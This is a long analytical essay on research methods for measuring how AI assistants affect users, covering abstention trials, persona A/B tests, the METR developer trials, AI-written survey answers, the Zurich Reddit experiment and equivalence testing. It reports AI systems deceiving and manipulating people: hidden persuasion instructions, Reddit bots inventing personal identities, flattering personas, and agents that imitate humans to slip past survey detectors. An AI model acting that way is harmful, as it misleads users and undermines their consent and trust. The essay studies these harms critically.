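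The experiment measures the effect of having access to AI as a whole. The researchers removed the assistant's flattery, its accurate answers, its recipes and the hours spent using it, all at once. People used whatever else they had instead, and 7.7% of responses to an open question mentioned turning to another person for help or company that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. A perfectly honest assistant that never flattered anyone could displace those exchanges with other people just as much, possibly more. A developer therefore cannot tell from this experiment which behaviour to change, or whether changing any behaviour would help.

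The result also concerns a short break from AI for people who already depend on it to some extent, while their friends and colleagues keep using it. Life without ever having adopted AI might be different. The study excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed some of the most attached users.

Still, the abstention experiment fits with the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, in which adding a daily personal conversation with AI made people lonelier. Most participants in the abstention experiment used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect on loneliness may not be limited to people who seek company from a chatbot.

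### A warmer persona for new users

To learn what one behaviour does in ordinary use, someone has to vary it in a product people use for their own purposes. The company behind Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, did this in December 2025 by randomly assigning 9,586 newly registered users to a "relational" or a "non-relational" persona for 18 days. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. One of them is affiliated with the company.

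Both personas used the same model, which has about 8 billion parameters, and the same features. Only the system prompts differed. The relational persona had instructions to acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, to say "we", and to ask how the user felt the conversation was going. The non-relational persona had to give the answer first, briefly and with bullet points. The comparison therefore did not isolate warmth. The prompts also changed length and formatting, and perhaps honesty, because the relational persona was supposed to "prioritize de-escalation over being right" when a user was upset.

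Users with the relational persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages, had 8.1% more sessions and received 12.3% more files, such as images, slides or reports. These estimates are far less precise than Li and colleagues make them appear, because their main analysis of counts uses a Poisson model, whose usual standard errors assume that the variance of a count equals its mean. The number of rounds had a mean of 10.8 and a variance of about 1,700, because a few people used the chatbot heavily.

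A simpler regression in the paper's appendix avoids this assumption. It gives 2.3 extra rounds per user (interval 0.7 to 4.0) and 0.22 extra files (interval 0.02 to 0.43). The average effects remain without the assumption, but some of the differences between types of user may not. For example, the paper reports 18.7% more files in the first session for people who began by asking for information, but the number of files varied so widely that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

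The effect is in the same direction as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people rated warmer models as more engaging. However, Kirk and colleagues scheduled about 20 sessions per person, while the average Agnes user had 1.7 sessions in 18 days. An experiment with so little use per person can show that warmth brings some people back, but it can show little about whether warmth makes them dependent.

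Longer conversations also don't mean that users are better off. The relational persona asks people how they feel, so some of the extra rounds may be replies to those questions. People may also write more because the chatbot is good company, because it has misunderstood their request, or because they can't sleep. Counting rounds in the logs doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Files seem closer to a benefit, but Li and colleagues state that their output measures do not establish whether users achieved their aims. A student might receive three reports and hand in none. They did not ask users whether the files were good, whether they trusted false statements, how lonely they felt, or what they would otherwise have done with the time. The study therefore supports only the claim that a relational persona increases use.

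### What each design can test

| | Covert persuasion | Abstention | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed at random | A hidden instruction to argue about one policy | 14 days without AI, or one | The chatbot's manner |
| Who controls the data | The researchers, who ran the platform | The researchers hold the surveys, and OpenAI holds the full usage records | The company, which worked with academics |
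| Main outcomes | Political attitudes | Loneliness, social life, well-being | Messages, sessions, files |
| Alignment claim it can test | A hidden instruction of this kind would not change users' views much | Having an assistant does not leave users lonelier | A warmer manner does not increase how much people use the chatbot |

Each team had to accept a limitation. Velez and colleagues controlled the assistant's behaviour and measured what people believed, but participants had a financial reason to use the platform. Zhao and colleagues studied people's own assistants but could not alter them. Li and colleagues controlled the behaviour of a real product but did not measure welfare.

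A company could combine these advantages fairly cheaply by surveying a random sample of users in both arms of an A/B test. If a fifth of the Agnes users had answered a loneliness questionnaire, each group would have had about 960 respondents, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations. The main risk is that the persona would also affect who answers, so the team would need to compare response rates between the arms and follow up with some non-respondents.

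### Experiments that companies keep to themselves

Companies run such experiments all the time, but outsiders rarely see them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that social media platforms' own experiments are typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce, and that their partnerships with academics are rare and selective. Much the same is true of AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, gave no figures in its account of the GPT-4o A/B test.

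Companies publish some of their experiments. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week test at Alibaba, in which 5,940 customer service agents handled about 2.56 million chats, some of them with an AI assistant. No outside team could have arranged a trial on that scale. But the company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the test ended, which left no control group for measuring effects that take longer to appear.

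The published experiments may also be unrepresentative of all those that were run. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) discusses how companies can publish selectively, bury internal research, and restrict outsiders who try to collect their own evidence. If a company tested a warmer persona in ten markets and allowed publication of only the two tests in which users seemed to benefit, each paper could be accurate and readers would still get the wrong impression. Registering every test and its outcome measures in advance would at least reveal how many results were missing.

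Researchers without access have several alternatives, each with a cost:

- They can build their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did. This gives them full control, but they have to persuade people to use it.
- They can block a commercial assistant, which tests its presence but none of its particular behaviours.
- They can ask users to donate their conversation histories. The data are real, but nobody has randomised anything, and those who donate may be unusual.
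- They can alter what users see with a browser extension.

*Outer Limits* (2026) describes a social media field experiment in which a browser extension reordered the posts in participants' feeds without the platform's cooperation. A similar extension for a chatbot could add a request for frankness to each message, or remove opening compliments before the user reads the reply. This would test the effect of one behaviour while people work on their own problems in the product they already use. The extension would miss conversations on phones, and an update to the website could break it during the study.

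European law may soon give outside researchers more access to ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation requires independent audits, risk assessments and data access. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, according to Search Engine Journal. The law firm Slaughter and May says vetted researchers will be able to get data for studies of systemic risks, subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets.

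The new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU but accounts for only part of what people use the assistant for. The duties may not cover a request for help with a quarrel, for example. Experience with social media also gives reason for caution, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites problems such as gatekeeping, missing data and restrictions on use in the data channels that large platforms already offer researchers.

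Researchers with access to ordinary usage logs would still be comparing self-selected users. Records of A/B tests that OpenAI has run would be more valuable, because the company has already assigned users to versions at random. Researchers could use these records to check outcomes that the company had not considered when it chose which version to release, such as whether users of the more popular version later expressed more regret about its advice.

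## Who takes part, and what may be done to them?

To measure how an assistant affects its users, researchers often need some people to go without it. People willing to do so are becoming hard to recruit, as METR found when it tried to repeat a trial with software developers.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR ran the first trial between February and June 2025. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

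In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

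Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than these estimates. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

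Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on six of them and five hours on each of the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 77. If she keeps those four out of the trial, it covers 60 hours of work, which AI cuts to 57. The estimated saving is then 5%, although the true saving across all ten tasks is 23%. Random assignment can't correct this, because she removes the tasks before the researchers assign any.

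Some tasks also disappeared afterwards. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of the benefit. (METR also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several AI agents at once, and that error could go either way.)

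Nobody knows how large the bias is. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and AI helped in those cases about as much as in the most favourable cases in the data. This is only a rough illustration, partly because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff to bring out a large difference.

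METR had made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In February it said it was working on a new design and listed several options. More people might comply if the experiments were shorter and more intensive, with higher pay. Giving developers fixed tasks would prevent them from withholding any, but the trial would no longer cover work they had chosen themselves. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make withholding less of a problem, but even more developers might refuse to join.

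Both trials measured productivity, so they don't test an alignment claim. But the same recruitment problem affects any trial that asks some participants to go without AI. The people missing from METR's trial were probably those who gained most from AI. In a trial of whether an assistant makes people dependent, the missing people could be those it harms most, since dependent users are especially unlikely to agree to give it up. The two-week abstention experiment probably had this problem.

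Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids this problem because everyone keeps using AI, but it answers a different question.

### Who is missing from online panels?

Many experiments on chatbots recruit from online panels, whose members take part in studies for small payments. The requirements for a privacy survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) were fairly ordinary. Participants had to be adults, live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98% for their previous work on the platform. Such a sample contains no children and probably very few people in crisis, who are unlikely to fill in questionnaires reliably. A survey in English also leaves out people who don't speak English.

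These gaps matter most when harm is concentrated in a few users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are in a mental health crisis, and the chatbot seriously harms a tenth of them and nobody else, or two of every 1,000 users. If only 0.2% of a panel's members are in crisis, a trial of the chatbot with 1,000 panel members would produce an average of 0.2 cases of serious harm, and about four out of five such trials would produce none.

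Recruiting more people from the same panel is an inefficient way to make a sample more representative. Researchers can give extra weight to participants from under-represented groups, but only if some took part. An adult panel has no participants under 18, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's emotional-reliance score for that age group. Researchers also can't safely assume that other countries would give the same results, since Google DeepMind's Indian participants often responded differently from its British and American ones.

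Researchers can recruit through schools or clinics instead, as the Boston study of patients with upcoming appointments did. This takes longer and usually produces smaller samples, but a hundred people from the group at risk may be more informative than thousands from outside it.

### Answers written by AI

People who join a panel may not answer the questions themselves. Xu and Malkin looked for AI-written answers in a survey about drones, which they gave to 250 people in July and August 2025. They recruited through Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Their software recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who did at least one of the following:

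- admitted to using AI;
- pasted text at least once per open-ended question;
- copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere.

In the basic five-minute survey, these rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced the number flagged from four in 50 to none, although a difference that small could be due to chance. On MTurk, the researchers disabled copy and paste, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may have used AI anyway, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

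Everyone on Prolific denied using AI when asked. Unusual questions were more helpful for identifying AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants. Suspected AI users also tended to call a red ball "spherical" rather than "round". But Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, so they could not calculate how many cases their rules missed or how many people they wrongly suspected.

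If AI-written answers do not depend on which version of a chatbot the participant used, they dilute its effect:

observed effect = (1 - share of AI answers) × effect on people.

A true difference of 5 points would appear as 4.6 if 8% of answers came from AI, and as 0.8 if 83.7% did. The real reduction might be smaller, because Xu and Malkin flagged people for AI use in open-ended answers and did not know whether they had also used AI for the multiple-choice questions. AI answers can also bias results. Suspected AI users gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice questions, and reported being more comfortable with drones capturing their image in places such as bedrooms. An AI that has read a flattering conversation might also predict a flattered person's rating and submit it, which would make an effect appear where there was none.

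Detection is harder if an AI agent completes the whole survey. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and compared them with people's. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a particular person throughout. An agent with suitable instructions can avoid any single behavioural clue, but combining several clues raised the average detection score by 0.14. That score is the probability that a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

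*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, may also no longer reliably separate people from machines. When Xu and Malkin tried their survey on agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer, but researchers can hardly rely on agents to do so.

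Removing participants suspected of using AI to answer can introduce another bias into studies of AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to answer survey questions may also ask it to settle arguments and write difficult messages. A study of dependence that excludes these people may lose some of the participants most relevant to it. Paying people to answer a few questions under supervision, for instance on a video call, would be more expensive but would keep these participants in the sample.

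### Harm that researchers may not cause

Researchers can't randomly assign people to something they expect to cause serious harm, so they study a milder version. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to chatbots with hidden incentives. The research team had ethics approval, but limited the scenarios to harms that were neither extreme nor illegal, and excluded subjects such as self-harm. The experiments on sycophancy used low-stakes quarrels for similar reasons, and Google DeepMind let people invest only a small bonus.

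If flattery makes people slightly less willing to apologise to a friend, it could also make someone with a delusion less willing to see a doctor. But this is an extrapolation, and the effect could be smaller, because people may be more careful when the stakes are high, or larger, because fear may make them more vulnerable.

Researchers can sometimes study more serious harms by randomly assigning protection against them. Suppose a company has a new safeguard for users in distress and does not know whether it works. It could give the safeguard to a random half of those users and leave the others with the existing product. Nobody would be worse off than before unless the safeguard backfired. But if the company already had good evidence that the safeguard worked, withholding it would be hard to justify.

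### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One research team avoided the artificial setting of a laboratory by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. The team, which had proposed the project at the University of Zurich, chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

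The researchers describe their design in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to reply to posts without disclosing that AI had written the replies. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions:

- The generic version used only the text of the post.
- The personalised version also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
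- The community version used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose one. The researchers covered 1,061 posts but discarded those that the poster or someone else later deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
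| Community AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The study randomised which AI version replied to a post, but not whether a person or an AI replied. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. People choose which posts to answer and may write their replies quickly, whereas each AI comment had been picked as the best of 16. More than half the posts also dropped out of the analysis. The randomised comparison between the personalised and generic versions shows no clear benefit from profiling the people who wrote the posts.

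The comments also contained false testimony. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from an archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, in 42.9% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Someone who awarded a delta to a supposed survivor may have been responding to an invented life story. The results can't separate the effect of such stories from that of the arguments.

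### What the ethics committee knew

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university's account is less favourable. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee received an application in April 2024 for four studies on reducing political polarisation, one of which involved AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". Its advice, which was not legally binding, was that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

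The forum prohibited undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not ask the moderators for permission. The moderators say in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused. They also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

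The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. By then the university had issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but had said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

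### The researchers' defence and the objections

The researchers made a serious argument that paid participants, who know they are being observed, may not react as people do in ordinary life. They said that telling forum members about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that people on this forum ask to have their views challenged. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they argued that malicious actors could already use the same methods "for far more dangerous reasons".

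Critics objected first to the lack of consent. The forum's members had agreed to be challenged by other people, which is not consent to being profiled and deceived by a machine. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum as a whole, because members may stop taking part if they suspect they are arguing with bots.

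Ethics committees do sometimes allow research without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the conditions she would have checked:

1. The risks are no greater than those of daily life.
2. No other method can answer the question.
3. The likely gain in knowledge is worth proceeding without consent.
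4. The researchers inform participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data.

For research within a community, Hurst would also require permission from the people responsible for it, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She thought the AI's claim to be a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

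The second condition is the most interesting for research on AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That is safer, but it can't show whether an author would have changed their mind in a live exchange. Velez and colleagues' covert persuasion experiment on basic income comes closer to an alternative. They hid the assistant's instruction, but participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Their results also support the Zurich researchers' complaint that laboratory experiments can be a poor guide to ordinary use, and they obtained those results without experimenting on people who had never agreed to take part.

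With their method, few of the people they invited enrolled, and the warning may have made participants more suspicious. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so the method doesn't test how people respond to an AI posing as a human. Researchers who want to study that could recruit volunteers for a forum and tell them that some members might be bots. This would probably underestimate the effect on people who had no such warning, but that loss of realism seems acceptable for the sake of consent.

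### Consent, monitoring and debriefing

Approved studies can also withhold information. In the experiments described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they had given informed consent, and a university committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had reviewed the research. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) agreed to talk to a chatbot that imitates human behaviour, without knowing which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview and allowed participants to withdraw their data.

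Monitoring can protect people during a conversation. In the Boston clinic study, supervising physicians could stop the chatbot under preset safety criteria. The Zurich researchers also monitored their accounts by reading every comment, but they were judging their own experiment, and they let through one in which the AI posed as a survivor of statutory rape. An independent reviewer with the power to stop the study might have objected.

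Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and correcting any false beliefs. Costello and colleagues measured how well this worked in their first experiment, in which an AI increased people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the first AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment.

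This is good evidence that a detailed debriefing can undo a false belief, at least immediately. Some participants may have lowered their rating because they now knew which answer the researchers considered correct. The persuasive conversations had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories, so correcting only the one discussed may leave those beliefs stronger than before. A follow-up a month later would show whether either effect lasted.

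A debriefing also has to reach the people affected. Costello and colleagues could debrief each participant before they left. In the Reddit experiment, 40 days passed between the researchers' message to the moderators and the public announcement. Someone who had stopped visiting the forum, or who had read the comments without replying, may never have seen the announcement.

### Tests on a company's own users

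Companies often compare product versions without asking users to consent to each test. They usually rely on the general terms that people accept when they sign up. Swissinfo reports that in 2014 academics, lawyers and politicians criticised Facebook for secretly changing thousands of people's news feeds to see how positive and negative posts affected their moods. Facebook defended the test's purpose but later admitted that it had conducted the test in the wrong way.

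There is a reasonable argument for allowing some tests of this kind. If a company could responsibly give either of two versions to everyone, assigning users to them at random exposes nobody to an unacceptable product and may show which is better. Requiring consent for every wording change would make such comparisons rare, so companies would release more changes untested.

The argument depends on both versions being acceptable. It doesn't cover a test in which a company suspects that one version makes people dependent, or gives an assistant a hidden aim that conflicts with users' interests. It also doesn't cover a test aimed at people in crisis, who may be less able to notice a problem or leave. For these tests, a company could ask for specific consent, have outsiders review the plan, and decide in advance what evidence of harm would end the test early.

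After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try new versions before a wider release. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic or better informed than most users, so the company would still need to watch for harm after release. But volunteers could agree in advance to answer questions about their well-being and to let researchers contact them later, which few users do when they accept a product's terms.

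## Can a study show that a system does no harm?

Many alignment claims are negative, such as a developer's claim that its assistant does not manipulate users, make them lonelier or leave them dependent on it. A trial that compares the assistant's users with a control group and gets p = 0.4 does not confirm such a claim. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if the assistant had no effect, and the same data might be just as unsurprising if the assistant did some harm.

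Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### The smallest effect that would matter

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has some uncertainty. A study can, however, rule out effects large enough to matter, provided the researchers decide beforehand how large that is. In an equivalence test, they set a bound on each side of zero, such as -0.1 and 0.1 standard deviations. They then test whether the data are incompatible with an effect at or beyond either bound. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.)

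Suppose two trials test whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, and both estimate an increase of 0.02 standard deviations:

| People per group | p-value | 90% interval | Rules out an increase of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | -0.14 to 0.18 | No |
| 3,200 | 0.42 | -0.02 to 0.06 | Yes |

Neither result is significant, but only the larger trial supports the claim that the chatbot does not make people noticeably lonelier. The smaller trial has the higher p-value, so someone who took a high p-value as a sign of safety would trust the wrong trial.

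A developer who claims only that a system does no harm needs just one of the two tests, because a large benefit would not contradict the claim.

Choosing the bound requires a judgement about people's welfare. When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for choosing one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is reasonable for basic research but a bad rule for safety claims, because a company could make its test easier to pass by recruiting fewer people. With 100 people per group, the bound would be about 0.41 standard deviations.

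It is better to work out what an effect would mean for users. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 10% of users are above a worrying level, raising everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations would increase that share to 11.9%. For a product with 100 million users, that is 1.9 million more people. A developer might still consider this acceptable, but it should have to say so before seeing the data.

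### How many people does a null result need?

The rule that a trial needs about 16/d² people per group comes from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*. In a comparison of two groups of n people, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to get there 80% of the time. Setting

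d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

and solving for n gives roughly 16/d². An effect of 0.2 therefore needs 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600.

Equivalence tests need slightly more people. Lakens gives 429 per group for bounds of 0.2 and 1,713 for bounds of 0.1, assuming that the true effect is exactly zero. If the system does a little harm, say 0.05, showing that the harm is below 0.1 takes about 5,000 people per group.

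By the same rule, a trial with n people per group can reliably detect effects of about 4/√n or larger. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Their analysis covered 78 chatbot users and 77 word-game players, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.45.

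The table shows how much harm some published null results leave possible. The figures for the first two trials are calculated from group sizes (assuming four equal groups in the sycophancy trial), and the figure for the third is calculated from that trial's p-value.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Largest harm within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | Loneliness | About 0.31, if the groups did equally well |
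| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Time spent with others | About 0.18 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day | Psychological well-being two weeks later | About 0.19 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | Emotional health | 0.05 |

Only the trial by Kirk and colleagues rules out a harm of 0.1. With about 800 people in each group, a simple comparison would have given an interval of about ±0.10. The trial's interval was ±0.05, and most of the improvement appears to come from adjusting for people's scores before the trial. Without that adjustment, the same precision would have required four times as many participants.

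The null result for Replika also doesn't conflict with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that people became less lonely without AI. That difference was 0.10 standard deviations, which Guingrich and Graziano had little chance of detecting. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, but they could detect a smaller one partly because they surveyed each person several times.

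An effect can also be detectable but too small to matter much, as with covert persuasion in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

Even a narrow interval applies only to the comparison in the trial. If warm and cold models cause a harm equally, for example, comparing them will not reveal it. Guingrich and Graziano make a similar point about the four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, which had no group without a chatbot.

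### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial of average loneliness is not designed to find the one user in ten thousand whom a chatbot encourages to stop taking essential medication. If nobody in the trial comes to serious harm, researchers can still calculate how common such harm might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is

(1 - p)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no cases among n participants falls to 5% when the true rate p is about 3/n, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with a trial that found no cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero.

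For 2,000 participants, the upper bound is 0.15%, or 1.5 million people among a billion users. The trial gives no reason to think that so many are being harmed, but it cannot rule it out. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule to say that after no cases among n patients, three could quite possibly occur among the next n. A developer could therefore find no cases in one trial and three in a repeat with the same system.

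In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,996 participants could end any conversation and alert the researchers with a "Report Harm" button, and they used it only for technical problems. The upper bound on the rate of reported harm is again 0.15%. But people who believe something false that a chatbot told them have no reason to press the button. If only half the people harmed would have reported it, the upper bound on the rate of all harm, reported or not, is 0.3%.

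The bound also applies only to people who resemble the participants and use the system as they did. Online panels probably include very few people in crisis.

Many serious harms also occur without AI, so researchers need to know whether the system makes them more common. Lehr's formula works for proportions if p(1 - p) replaces the variance. Detecting an increase from one case per 1,000 people to two would take about 24,000 people per group, far more than any trial in the table had.

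### Averages and vulnerable users

A harm can be common among vulnerable users and still hardly affect the average. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot lowers their well-being by half a standard deviation, while nobody else is affected. Average well-being falls by 0.025 standard deviations, which is well inside the interval from Kirk and colleagues. Detecting a change that small would take about 25,600 people per group. If the chatbot also raised everyone else's well-being by about 0.026 standard deviations, the average would not change, and it could not reveal the harm at any sample size.

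Most trials include too few vulnerable people to analyse them separately. Guingrich and Graziano used measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions to divide their chatbot users into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their relationships (p = 0.40), and the researchers concluded that vulnerable people did not appear to report different impacts. But with so few people, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. They were also comparing people's own judgements of the chatbot's influence. A more direct test would compare the well-being of vulnerable chatbot users with that of vulnerable people who played word games.

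Even trials with a thousand or more participants have trouble showing that an effect differs between groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why:

1. A trial splits its participants into two equal subgroups and estimates the effect in each.
2. Each estimate uses half the people, and subtracting one from the other adds their uncertainty. The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect.
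3. Suppose the difference is half as large as the overall effect, for example because the effect is 25 points in one subgroup and 15 in the other.
4. The difference is then four times smaller relative to its standard error, so detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting this difference. If the difference is statistically significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

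In the sycophancy trial, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the effects were stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no significant differences on their main outcomes. They concluded that sycophancy can affect "even the median user". That may be true, but the trial was barely large enough to detect effects of 0.2 in the whole sample, so it would probably have missed an effect that was 50% larger in people with weaker social ties.

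The figure of 16 depends on the assumption in step 3. If all the harm falls on one of two equal subgroups, the difference between them is twice the overall effect, and the trial needs no extra people. But vulnerable users are seldom half of a sample. In the example where they are 5%, a trial with 800 people per group would have about 40 vulnerable people in each. If the researchers tested only that subgroup, they would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting its loss of half a standard deviation. If they tested ten subgroups with a Bonferroni correction, the chance would be under 30%.

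Directly recruiting 64 vulnerable people per group would raise the chance of detection to 80% and cost much less than enlarging the general sample. Ethical limits on exposing participants to harm would be especially strict in such a trial.

### Evidence from outside trials

Drug regulators face the same problem with rare side effects. As the biostatistics blog post *rule of three* (2008) explains, drug companies choose the size of a trial to show that a drug works, so rare reactions come to light only through surveillance after it goes on sale. For AI systems, four kinds of evidence could play a similar role:

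| Evidence | Comparison group | Denominator | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | None | Conversations, not people | Usually none |
| Incident reports | None | None | Varies |
| Clinical case series | None | None | Usually yes |
| Staged release with monitoring | Yes, if access is randomised | Users with access | None, unless outsiders can see the data |

Usage logs can contain enough conversations to reveal rare behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. But they analysed single transcripts, so they could not tell how many people were affected. If every user has 50 conversations a year and one in 1,000 conversations is dangerous, the share of users affected could be as high as 5%, if nobody has more than one dangerous conversation, or as low as 0.1%, if all of the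 affected users' conversations are dangerous.

Classification errors also matter more when events are rare. If a classifier flags one conversation in 1,000 overall, and wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless conversations, about half of its flags are false.

Incident reports include complaints, news stories and court cases. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. A single well-documented case can show that a system is capable of a dangerous reply, and no null result can refute that. But the number of reports depends on publicity as well as harm, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Some reported cases may also be coincidences. If three in 10,000 people develop psychosis in a given year without any influence from AI, then 30,000 of 100 million chatbot users would develop it anyway, and many of them would have discussed their beliefs with the chatbot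 beforehand.

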